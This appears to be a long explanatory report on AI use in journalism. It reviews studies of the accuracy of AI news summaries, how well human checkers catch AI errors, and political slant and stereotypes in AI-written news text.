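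Every tool except Gemini beat the human summaries in the short format. The AI versions contained more facts and almost no hallucinations, and the plainest prompt, "Give me a short summary of this document", scored highest for accuracy. But the long AI summaries included only about half the facts in the human ones and had more hallucinations than the short AI versions. People took three to four hours to write each summary, while the tools took about a minute.

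The result for short summaries is easy to believe, since the team rated the AI summaries above its own. The result for long summaries is harder to interpret. A 200-word account of a council meeting has room for little beyond the main votes, so most people would include the same things. At 500 words, the writer has to choose among smaller items, such as a resident's complaint or a delayed contract, and two reporters would choose differently. Some of the missing half may therefore reflect a different but equally good selection. A second set of human summaries would have shown how much people agree on what to include.

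Different choices can't explain the extra hallucinations, though, so the advice from the tests is sensible. Schellmann recommends using short summaries for background research, with a person checking the facts, and says newsrooms should not publish the long ones. All four tools date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

The same team got far worse results when the tools had to find the papers themselves. It gave five AI research tools four scientific papers, asked for related work and compared the results with the papers' own citations. Most of the tools found less than 6% of the cited papers, though Semantic Scholar found about half in one test. A paper's citations are not the only reasonable reading list, so a low match does not by itself prove that a tool chose badly, but the tools also disagreed with one another.

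### Why chatbot answers are a different test

In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, reported that 45% of AI assistants' answers to news questions had at least one significant problem. Critics of AI news quote this figure most often, and it also comes from a test in which the tools had to find their own sources.

For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June. The questions came from real audiences and ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant added its own opinions. The study covered more than 3,000 answers in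 total, including those to extra questions that individual broadcasters chose.

Only 20% of the answers had a significant problem with accuracy, though the 45% is sometimes quoted as if that share were false. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and included claims that the cited page did not support and answers with no source. Missing context affected 14%. Gemini raised the total, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three.

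Some mistakes were still remarkable. Copilot told Dutch journalists that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, that he had died on 21 April. Gemini said a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the law banned only selling and supplying them.

The raters had an interest in the outcome. Broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, and the raters often judged how an assistant had treated their own employer's work. They also asked the assistants to use their own outlet's stories where possible, which may have led to some strained citations. ChatGPT, for example, answered the question about the pope partly by citing the Wikipedia page of the Finnish broadcaster Yle. No human-written answers were mixed in with the AI ones, so it is hard to know how a reporter's work would have fared under the same rules.

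The BBC had run a smaller version of the test on the same four assistants in December 2024. Among the BBC's answers, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. The first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

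A newsroom summarising tool has an easier task than these assistants had, because somebody gives it the right article. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, about the same day's BBC stories. Four of the six answered more than 90% correctly. In a one-day comparison, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71% when the chatbots had no answer options.

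Suzgun and colleagues then had three AI models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. The chatbot had found the wrong source or nothing useful in 71.5% of them, and had found the right source but misread it in only 3.3%.

A tool that already has the article could also attach a fact to the wrong person, mix up dates, let its own assumptions override the text, or drop a qualifier such as "proposed". Together with the misreadings, these mistakes account for 289 wrong answers, or 2.3% of the 12,600 answers the chatbots gave. All three models agreed on just over half of the errors, so the breakdown is approximate. A multiple-choice question about one detail also can't detect an omission. Even so, most errors in chatbots' answers about the news happen before the chatbot starts to summarise anything.

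This makes the 45% figure weak evidence about summaries that newsrooms produce. A bullet-point summary above its own article doesn't have the kind of sourcing problem the EBU found, and it won't rely on a page from 2006, as one Copilot answer about bird flu did. An editor can also read the summary before publication, while nobody checks a chatbot's reply before it reaches the reader.

The EBU's findings on quotations are more relevant because the same mistakes could appear in a newsroom summary. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it, and in several cases the assistant had found the right page. Perplexity cited a BBC story on a strike by Birmingham refuse workers but changed a union leader's phrase "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. ChatGPT attributed a quotation from Ukraine's economy minister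 to Volodymyr Zelensky, although the page it cited named the right speaker.

The full range of errors matters for reporters who ask a chatbot for background instead of giving it documents, because they use the same products as the public, and those products have difficulty finding the right source.

### The BBC's own summaries

The BBC also uses AI to summarise its news. In June 2025, after 18 months of internal tests, it announced public trials of two tools, according to NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025). At a Glance summarises longer articles in bullet points. Style Assist rewrites stories from partner organisations in the BBC's house style, a job that can take a journalist about 30 minutes.

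The BBC's rules for these tools avoid the main weaknesses of the Washington Post's podcast. Journalists use a single approved prompt for At a Glance, so the BBC can test it thoroughly and every reader of an article gets the same summary. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi report in *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths* that a journalist must approve every AI-assisted story before publication and that a label explains how the BBC used AI. The BBC's *Accuracy, trust, and style* (2025) describes how the BBC worked with journalists in its nations and regions to define accuracy and assess hallucinations for Style Assist.

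The public trials were meant instead to find out whether the bullet points help readers grasp an article's main points and whether Style Assist makes reformatting faster. Yu and colleagues found that AI versions almost always keep the main idea, so a summary that left out a safety rule could still do well on the first measure. The journalist who approves the summary is responsible for catching the missing rule, and can do so only by comparing the summary with the full article.

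## Whether human checking catches the errors

Newsrooms that publish AI text usually promise that a person will check it first, which the industry calls keeping a human in the loop. Defenders of AI count on this check to keep errors out of print, while critics expect it to fail. Felix Simon, in *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media*, warns that journalists who are tired or short of time may approve whatever the AI produces because it is easier. The number of errors that get through depends on how many each checker misses and whether the checkers miss the same ones.

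### How errors get past several checkers

Suppose an AI tool makes errors at a rate e, and three checkers read its output in turn. The first misses a share m1 of the errors, the second a share m2 and the third a share m3. If their misses are independent, so that an error that fooled one checker is no more likely than any other to fool the next, then:

published error rate = e × m1 × m2 × m3

In an example with invented numbers, an AI tool writes 1,000 summaries, and 100 of them contain an error. A second AI model screens them and misses 50 of the errors. The reporter misses a fifth of those 50, and the editor misses half of the remaining 10. Only 5 errors reach readers, even though two of the three checkers each missed half the errors that reached them.

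An editor may only glance at a summary if they know the reporter has read it, and the reporter may also check it less carefully if they know a model has screened it. The table shows what happens to the same 100 errors.

| Invented example | Second model misses | Reporter misses | Editor misses | Errors published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each checks as if alone | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5 |
| Editor trusts the reporter | 50% | 20% | 90% | 9 |
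| Reporter also trusts the model | 50% | 40% | 90% | 18 |

The newsroom still officially has three checks, but more than three times as many errors reach readers. Something similar happened at Ars Technica, where the reporter who published a false quotation shared the byline with a colleague, Kyle Orland. "He trusted me to provide accurate quotes, and I failed him," the reporter wrote, as quoted by Aftermath. Fortune (2024) reported that the editor of the Cody Enterprise, a Wyoming newspaper, admitted he "failed to catch" quotations that AI had invented for a reporter who was new to journalism.

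Checkers who never communicate can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to spot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of 100 errors are obvious and two checkers each miss 10% of them. The other half are subtle, and each checker misses 90% of those. Each checker misses 50 errors overall, so the formula predicts that 25 will get past both, but about 41 will, nearly all of them subtle.

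Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and checked them with general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All 11 ranked systems missed the same seven errors. If they had missed errors independently, multiplying their miss rates would give an expected total of far less than one error missed by all 11.

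The systems still differed enough that combining them helped, and together they caught 93 errors. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. A newsroom that wants an automatic second check should therefore probably use a different model. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and an AI model decided which review comments matched the planted errors, with only spot checks by a person.

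Checkers can also add errors, which the formula doesn't account for. NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, worked with European media and researchers on "Green to Gray", an investigation that used satellite images and AI to map the loss of nature to construction. Anne Linn Kumano-Ensby, one of the project's leaders, said the people checking the AI's results introduced so much noise that the team had to clean up after them. She concluded that journalists have to understand a project's methods themselves to check its findings (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026, *Advarer mot enkel KI-kontroll i gravejournalistikk*).

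### How carefully people check after someone else

Social loafing is when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which people looked for errors in a document that someone else had already reviewed. The second reviewer spent less time and missed more errors when the first was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable.

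Participants in Cymek's own experiments searched for a hidden letter E in images that resembled mammograms. In one experiment, 57 people worked alone, as first inspectors, or as second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's marks. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. In the last quarter of the experiment, the partner's marks stopped appearing, which left second inspectors to find nine targets unaided. They found about three, roughly as many as people working alone. A first and a second inspector together found about six. So a second reader who hurries is still useful, provided the first reader has checked the images too.

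In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it found. The robot was right for the first three rounds and then missed five defects in the fourth. Students working with it found 3.3 of the five on average, while those working alone found 4.2. The students with the robot still moved their viewing window over almost all of each board, so they seem to have looked at defects without noticing them.

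This experiment is close to a direct test of the critics' argument, because the machine made mistakes after a long run of good work, and the result supports them. It also gives defenders some support. The robot missed 5 of 96 defects in the whole experiment, and its human partner then missed fewer than two of those, whereas a person who missed 16% of all 96 would have missed about 15. But the robot only found defects and never created any, so the comparison applies better to an AI fact-checker like Der Spiegel's than to a tool that writes drafts.

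Rare errors are also harder to catch. Cymek sums up research on mammography and airport baggage screening with the line "if you don't find it often, you often don't find it". This supports the critics' prediction that checking will get weaker as AI improves. Airports deal with the problem by inserting fake weapon images into the X-rays, which keeps screeners alert.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. Correcting an AI error often means extra work for a reporter on deadline, and a newsroom that recruits enthusiasts to run its AI tools may end up with checkers who view AI favourably.

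Other experiments have found much less automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the general public. Participants made an identification, then could change it after seeing AI advice that contradicted it. They switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than that. Answering first may have protected them from automation bias. The experiment did not test whether people overlook a problem that the AI fails to mention, which is the more common danger for an editor reading a smooth summary.

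The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) helps explain why the results differ. Of the studies it reviews, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no automation bias all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did find it among experts reported much weaker effects. Editors are experts too, but a newsroom that expects them to approve dozens of items an hour gives them the same incentive to hurry as the online workers.

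None of these experiments tested journalists on news copy, so their percentages are a poor guide to how many errors an editor would miss. But the experiments give a reason to expect that a reporter checking an AI summary of her own story will do better than somebody seeing the material for the first time.

### Reporters checking summaries of their own stories

In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) asked three Norwegian news organisations what human checking costs them. VG, the country's largest newspaper, publishes about 200 new articles a day, and an AI model proposes headlines, search terms and similar details for all of them. A second model checks the suggestions before a journalist sees them. In October 2026 it rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then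 checks the remaining suggestions, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

The second model rejects one in six attempts, but that rate doesn't show how many faulty ones it misses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it rejected 167 of 1,000 attempts and that all 167 were faulty. If 170 of the 1,000 were faulty, journalists would see only 3 faulty suggestions. If 400 were faulty, they would see 233 among the 833 that passed.

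At Bergens Tidende, a regional daily in the same media group, Schibsted, reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. The paper does not currently let AI write them, but AI does write a short version of each finished story. The reporter checks it, then an editor does. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, gave Trattner these estimates:

- Writing a short version by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes.
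- Checking the AI's version takes a reporter who knows the story between a few seconds and a couple of minutes.
- The editor's look adds a minute or two.
- About one short version in ten needs a fix.

The two checks together take from just over one minute to about four, and a quick reporter can write the short version in less than four. AI saves more time if an editor would also have read a version written by the reporter. By contrast, in a survey of 3,200 employees at large companies by Workday, a software company, nearly 40% of the time that AI saved went on redoing its work. Trattner's explanation is that office workers often have to check something they did not produce, and must first find out what a right answer would look like.

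The usual problems at Bergens Tidende are clumsy grammar and summaries that miss what the reporter considers the main point. The development editor said hallucinations almost never occur, and as far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common", but she was talking about AI-generated content in general, so both statements can be true. Trattner cannot tell whether the summaries contain fewer errors because the task is narrow or whether reporters who know the story are quicker to spot them.

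All these figures are estimates, and Trattner writes that nobody had a measured one. He is not a neutral observer, because he directs a research centre at the University of Bergen that Schibsted and Bergens Tidende help fund, and he is preparing a grant application with the third organisation, Fjell-Ljom, a small local paper in the mountain town of Røros. The estimate of one fix in ten counts only the faults that somebody noticed. If reporters missed a fifth of all faults (another invented number), one short version in eight would be faulty, and about one in 40 would still be faulty when it reached the editor. At 15 to 20 stories a day, the editor would receive a faulty version every two or three days.

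Newsrooms could replace these guesses with measurements by using the airports' method. An editor would plant errors in a few AI summaries each week, count how many the reporter and the second reader each caught, and remove the rest before publication.

Other Norwegian accounts are less reassuring. Håvard Wannebo, one of two mentors who have visited 60 newsrooms to advise local papers on AI, says he has seen serious lapses. Silvola reports in *KI-mentorene har rundet 60 redaksjoner* (2026) that the mentors often have to slow newsrooms down. Fjell-Ljom has tested AI on hundreds of stories. Its editor, Liv Maren Mæhre Vold, and a colleague argue in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (2026) that a good model is not enough and that the newsroom has to control the whole workflow.

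### Checkers who do not know the material

Four large Norwegian news organisations had problems when they used AI for the quizzes they publish before each national election, which tell readers which party is closest to their views. This is a much harder task than writing short versions. For *The GenAI Catch-22*, Reisjå and Løvlie (2026) interviewed nine people at NRK, VG, the broadcaster TV2 and the newspaper Dagbladet over ten months around the 2025 election.

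TV2 gave its quiz to a student intern, partly because its experienced political journalists were busy. She used AI tools to navigate the party programmes and asked follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong, but not always when it looked right. The quiz, which readers completed 918,000 times, had four or five errors that she blamed on her own checking or on a mistaken definition.

One AI-generated quiz question was slanted because it contained "working capital", a phrase that opponents of Norway's wealth tax use to argue against it. The intern did not recognise the slant, but an economics journalist knew how the phrase was used and spotted it when the intern sent the quiz round for comments. The intern then took it out.

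At NRK, by contrast, the most experienced quiz maker in the study gave up on AI because correcting its output took longer than doing the work himself. Knowing the subject does not make every check quick. A reporter can compare a short version with a story she remembers, but the quiz maker had to look up a party's position in its programme to verify it, and looking it up was most of the job.

Dagbladet's quiz maker put his questions to two AI systems and double-checked the facts where their answers differed. This sensible check would have missed any mistake the two systems shared, and Litvak's results suggest that models sometimes share mistakes. Colleagues also checked the quiz, but he did not know whether they had used AI to do it. If they had, the same tool may have been checking its own output.

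Reisjå and Løvlie call the long-term danger a Catch-22, because newsrooms need experts to supervise AI, but heavy use of AI may leave them with fewer experts. They draw on a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that people lose skills when a machine does the work. Their interviews cover only ten months and cannot show that any journalist has lost skills. They do show a newsroom giving work to a beginner partly because it had AI, which is how such a loss could start. Reisjå was on leave from a job as a journalist at NRK, which gave her access but also ties to the people she studied.

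Even experienced journalists can accept bad suggestions in an unfamiliar kind of work. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) followed five students for 14 weeks in a university newsroom set up for the study. The students used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to turn news articles into short role-play videos for TikTok. One researcher acted as editor, sent videos back for changes and noted whether each fault came from the AI or the student. Two professional television journalists then used the tool for four weeks.

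| Faults the editor found | Major, needing a full reshoot | Minor |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 26 videos | 15, of which 11 from AI | 19, of which 15 from AI |
| Professionals, 6 videos | 6, of which 4 from AI | 8, of which 5 from AI |

The journalists accepted all the AI's faults and filmed them. They had not skimmed the text, because they had to speak the lines aloud. One professional performed a line about "training" railings, and when the editor asked whether that was a local expression, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." The most common major fault in the students' videos was a tone so positive that news sounded like advertising.

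These counts do not show that AI made the videos worse. The students used the tool for 20 of their 26 videos, so most faults would come from it in any case, and one student's three videos without it contained too little information to publish. The editor who judged where each fault came from knew how the students had made the videos. The stronger evidence is that trained journalists repeatedly missed faults she found glaring. Wang and colleagues think the journalists deferred to the AI because they knew news but not this kind of video.

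The editor caught the faults, however, and published only 16 of the students' videos. The journalists also improved. Every student's first video needed a full reshoot, but neither professional's third video needed any changes. This is the opposite of the decline in checking that critics predict, though an editor was criticising each video, and a reporter approving 30 summaries a day cannot expect that.

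The political tabloid The Daily Beast set up safeguards before trying AI on its "cheats", 150-word summaries of news stories, but an error still got through (Arana, 2026, *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*). One error cannot establish a failure rate, but it shows that a newsroom can have safeguards without knowing how many errors they miss. Expertise is not enough either if nobody compares the text with its source. The New York Times reporter who published a false quotation from Pierre Poilievre was the paper's Canada bureau chief.

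### Too much to check, and what is not there

Simon also objects that checking every item undercuts the main attraction of AI, which is doing more with less human work. NRK had this problem when analysing TikTok videos during the election campaign. Its AI manager told Reisjå and Løvlie that going through 10,000 AI-generated fact checks by hand was as impossible as going through the 10,000 videos. NRK narrowed the project to videos by parliamentary candidates and looked at which of them drew the most engagement. Double checks such as the one in Cleveland are practical because each story has a reporter who knows it, but the number of such stories cannot grow much faster than the number of reporters.

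Omissions are hard to catch even when there is time. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every AI system missed were all deletions. For example, Litvak removed from one paper the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, along with the details of whether they had registered their plans in advance. A careful reviewer would ask for both, because without them readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the one that worked.

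A checker can notice an omission only by knowing what should be there. Reporters at Bergens Tidende have that knowledge, so they can tell when a short version misses the main point. An editor who reads only the short version does not, so the reporter may be the only real check on omissions. When an AI tool searches thousands of documents and misses an important one, even the reporter has never seen what is missing. Every checker's miss rate is then 100%, so adding another checker does not reduce the errors.

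## Slant and stereotypes in AI-written text

Critics expect AI to repeat the loaded wording and stereotypes of the news it learned from, while some defenders hope it will tone them down. Editors can check a quotation against a recording, but they can't use one to decide whether a mayor "defended" a budget cut or "tried to justify" it. Both describe the same event, but "tried to justify" makes the mayor look worse.

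The largest test so far of slant in AI's wording supports those who defend its use in journalism. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Yan Xia and colleagues collected 13,777 political articles that 15 American outlets had published between January 2024 and June 2025. Five of the outlets lean left (such as MSNBC), five are near the centre (such as Reuters) and five lean right (such as Fox News). In February and March 2026, the researchers' software opened each article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet and asked each browser's built-in AI for a summary, producing 41,331 in total. Readers use these tools directly, so the summaries show what AI does to a story when no journalist edits the result.

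The summaries were broadly accurate. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted very few. Most of the others misattributed a claim, overinterpreted the article or added outside context. A researcher who read 880 sentences from 90 summaries found nine that were entirely invented, each in a different summary.

### How much slant the summaries removed

Xia and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rate every article and summary from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right) for the author's framing, tone and evaluative language, ignoring the views of people quoted. Averaged over the three browsers, the summaries were more neutral than the originals for 28.3% of the 2,919 left-leaning articles and 33.3% of the 2,477 right-leaning ones. For more than two-thirds of the slanted articles, the summary was as slanted as the original. The summaries of 94.7% of the 8,381 neutral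 articles were also neutral.

The paper also gives 2.6% as the share of neutral articles that gained a slant, which seems to conflict with 94.7% staying neutral. Totals in the appendix support the 5.3% that the second figure implies. The average browser produced 9,432 neutral summaries. It softened 1,651 slanted articles, and only 214 articles had ratings extreme enough to keep a slant after softening, so at least 1,437 of the neutral summaries came from slanted articles. That leaves at most 7,995 neutral articles that stayed neutral, so at least 4.6% of neutral articles gained a slant. The 2.6% is probably the average of the shares that moved left and right, just as the paper's overall figure for softened articles, 30.8%, is the average of 28.3% and 33.3%.

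The same appendix shows how much the browsers differ:

| Texts rated | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 2,919 | 8,381 | 2,477 |
| Edge summaries | 2,182 | 10,303 | 1,292 |
| Chrome summaries | 2,294 | 9,350 | 2,133 |
| Comet summaries | 2,666 | 8,642 | 2,469 |

Edge cut the number of slanted texts by 36%, Chrome by 18% and Comet by only 5%. Comet softened about a fifth of the right-leaning articles but gave almost as many other articles a slant to the right.

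These totals are better evidence than the percentages because GPT-5.2 graded the slant, and its mistakes can look like softening. If it wrongly rates a neutral article as left-leaning and then rates the summary correctly, the summary seems to have removed a slant that the article never had. But random mistakes would add as much slant as they removed, so the totals would not change. On a sample of 25 articles and 75 summaries, GPT-5.2 agreed with a person 80% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 79% of the time, so it was about as reliable as a second human reader.

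Some of the drop may come from summarising rather than from AI, because a short summary gives any grader fewer loaded phrases to notice and no journalist summarised the same articles for comparison. Tone also affects how models judge facts. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, gave four Chinese models different headlines for the same event. Emotional wording raised the models' ratings of the event's severity by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and positive wording lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. Adding the article's text reduced the effect on severity by 54% to 80%. GPT-5.2 read whole texts, which should have given it some protection. In a small comparison, people's ratings shifted in the same direction as the models', so using human graders would not remove the problem entirely.

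### Praise and criticism of the two parties

Xia and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate each text as positive, neutral or negative towards the Democrats and the Republicans. The browsers softened similar shares of articles favourable to the Democrats (34.9%) and critical of them (33.3%). They softened 41.2% of articles favourable to the Republicans but only 22.6% of those critical of them.

In absolute numbers, however, a typical browser softened more articles critical of Republicans (about 950) than favourable ones (about 344), because the sample had 4,203 critical articles and only 835 favourable ones. The original articles included five critical pieces for every favourable one. Comet's summaries kept that ratio and Chrome's barely changed it, but in Edge's it rose to about seven to one.

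To explain the gap, the researchers read 20 articles and their 60 summaries. Praise often came from flattering framing or a one-sided choice of quotations, which a summary easily loses. Criticism was more often the substance of the article, so a summary had to keep it. Criticism of Democrats was also often a side theme in articles that praised Republicans, and summaries drop side themes first. GPT-5.2 had rated 27% of the articles critical of Democrats as favourable to Republicans, but only 14% of those critical of Republicans as favourable to Democrats.

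This explanation is plausible, though it rests on five articles of each kind. It cannot explain why Edge softened 53% of pro-Republican articles and Comet 31%, since both summarised the same ones. The researchers found that Edge's wording was more guarded. Where Comet reported that an article argued it was misleading to blame Trump for something, Edge wrote that the article discussed whether he was responsible. Edge also called 6.6% of its summaries of pro-Republican articles "neutral", compared with 1.9% for pro-Democratic articles. The researchers conclude that Edge may be biased in how strongly it tones down pro-Republican content.

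The averages also hide differences between subjects. On immigration, the browsers softened 36% of right-leaning articles and 16% of left-leaning ones. They also slanted 10% of neutral articles to the left and 2% to the right. On Israel and the Middle East, they softened 45% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. A newsroom that tested a summarising tool on a mix of stories could find it balanced overall and miss a consistent tilt on its most contentious subject.

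### Models that settle in the middle

AI models tend to end up near the political centre even when asked not to. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on news articles already labelled left, centre or right. The models first classified 12,000 articles, evenly split among the three labels. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched 48% of the labels, compared with 33% expected from guessing, and all the commercial models classified too many articles as centrist.

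In a second test, each model wrote very short summaries of 1,000 articles under four instructions: be faithful to the article, write from the centre, write from the left, or write from the right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged the results. Centrist summaries were easy for every model, but the success rates for slanted ones varied widely:

| Model | Judged left when asked for left | Judged right when asked for right |
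|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52% | 32% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 12% | 7% |

Most of the failures were centrist. Few newsrooms want slanted summaries, but some publish versions for different audiences. An editor who asked one of these models for a conservative and a liberal account of the same budget would probably get a clear liberal one and a vaguer conservative one.

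Gemini 3 Pro, which judged the summaries, probably marked some slanted ones as neutral, because it was among the models that called too many articles centrist in the first test. This error cannot explain the gap between Grok and Qwen, since Gemini judged both. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that cautious safety training pushes models towards bland political language, but this is a guess, because they did not compare models that differed only in their training.

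Older studies disagree about how neutral AI news is. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2024) found that news written by people expressed more fear and disgust and less joy than text from six models. For *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) generated 56,700 articles from descriptions of 2,100 real ones. Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, showed a consistent political bias. A model can therefore be calmer than a journalist and still be politically biased. AI can also add slant to a published story, as it did when the Washington Post's podcast scripts presented a source's opinion as the paper's position.

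### Headlines

Many people read only headlines, which leave little room for context. Forbes, Reuters and the Associated Press use AI tools to suggest headlines, according to Sorrentino and colleagues.

In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) tested how AI models write headlines about Donald Trump's false claim, made in a presidential debate in September 2024, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The researchers took 14 articles on the subject from outlets across the political spectrum, including local ones and The Haitian Times, and had five models write headlines for them using 12 versions of the instructions. They then sorted the headlines by whether they called the claim false, discredited it less directly with a word such as "debunked", or let it stand.

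Overall, 53.3% of the headlines called the claim false, 28.2% discredited it indirectly and 18.5% did neither. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the claim uncorrected least often (13.8%), and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so most often (24.8%). These rates are approximate because the researchers sorted the headlines by keywords, a method that agreed with their own labels 79% of the time, and because some "uncorrected" headlines contained no falsehood to correct. One was about the mayor of Findlay, another Ohio town, managing a growing Haitian population. The results include no matching figures for the 14 headlines that journalists wrote, so they cannot show whether the models corrected the claim less often than the journalists did.

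The models significantly exaggerated the original headline's political lean in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash exaggerated it most often, in 5.8% of cases.

The clearest change was in how the headlines described the people involved. All five models mentioned ethnicity more often than the journalists had, and used "migrant" less. When Claude failed to correct the claim, its headline named an ethnic group 73% of the time, compared with 52% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Repeating a false accusation and naming the accused group in the same headline can do more harm than doing either alone. The test covered a single event in which the accusation was aimed at Haitians as a group, so the tendency may be weaker in other stories, and all five models are now well over a year old. Editors could still easily adopt the test by checking whether each AI headline about a disputed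 claim states the claim's status, and whether it adds group labels that the original did not use.

### Women and minorities in generated news

The best-known evidence of stereotypes in AI-written news dates from the first wave of chatbots. Fang, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Bias of AI-generated content*, gave seven models headlines from The New York Times and Reuters, had them write the articles, and compared the results with the originals. One measure was the share of gender-specific words that referred to women. When the original mentioned women, ChatGPT's version had a lower share 56.6% of the time, by an average of 24.5 percentage points. Grover's version had a lower share more often than any other model's, 73.9% of the time, by an average of 39.6 points.

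The 56.6% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers counted only originals that mentioned women, and almost any replacement article would tend to mention women less. The racial comparison avoids this problem because it averages increases and decreases over all the articles. Among words that refer to race, ChatGPT's share of words about Black people was 1.9 percentage points lower than the journalists', and its share about white people was 2.4 points higher. For Grover, the differences were 11.7 and 20.1 points. ChatGPT, the newer model, was therefore much closer to the human articles but still differed from them in the same direction.

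A model given only a headline must also invent the people in the story, so the experiment measured whom a model imagines by default. A reporter who drafts with AI normally supplies the names. The risk of stereotyping should be greater in illustrative examples and background paragraphs, where the reporter's notes do not specify who appears.

Fang and colleagues used the two news organisations as a proxy for unbiased writing, but human journalism is also biased. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Racial and Gender Bias* (2024) examined 123,337 images and 441,321 articles from The New York Times and Fox News. Racial and gender minorities were largely under-represented in the images and less prominent when they appeared. A model that matched The New York Times exactly would reproduce that imbalance.

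Newer tests find a bias towards men that depends on the task and the language. For *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria which sex they associated with 22 jobs and household roles. Eight models gave similar answers when asked directly, but the media they generated in major local languages skewed much more male. Outside the United States, the skew was far smaller and not statistically significant when the instructions were in English. A newsroom in Kenya or India that tested a tool only in English could therefore miss the problem. Kazemi and colleagues note that earlier research also found a male bias in media made by people.

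In fiction, where facts don't determine a character's gender, *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) found that the share of characters who were men ranged from 56% for R1-7B, a small model, to 65% for GPT-4o mini.

Neither of these newer tests repeats the comparison with real articles, so they cannot show how much the gap found by Fang and colleagues has closed. A more useful test for newsrooms would swap the names of a man and a woman in full interview notes instead of starting from a headline.

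### Whether the centre is a bias

Defenders can point to benefits from toning news down. Xia and colleagues cite research finding that partisan coverage makes people more hostile to the other side and that negative coverage drives many away from news altogether. The browsers removed or reduced anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and added it to only 2.3% of those that did not. They also removed clickbait from most of the few articles that used it.

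Toning news down may also bring readers back. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, ran two preregistered experiments in which AI rewrote headlines from liberal outlets for conservative readers. In the second, a more thorough reframing led conservatives to rate the headlines as more trustworthy and complete and made them more willing to engage, without putting liberals off. Changing the ideological frame worked better than changing surface wording. AI models overestimated the effect when asked to predict it, which is a reason not to let a model judge its own success. Trust is also an imperfect measure, because leaving out a true fact that readers dislike can make them trust a headline more.

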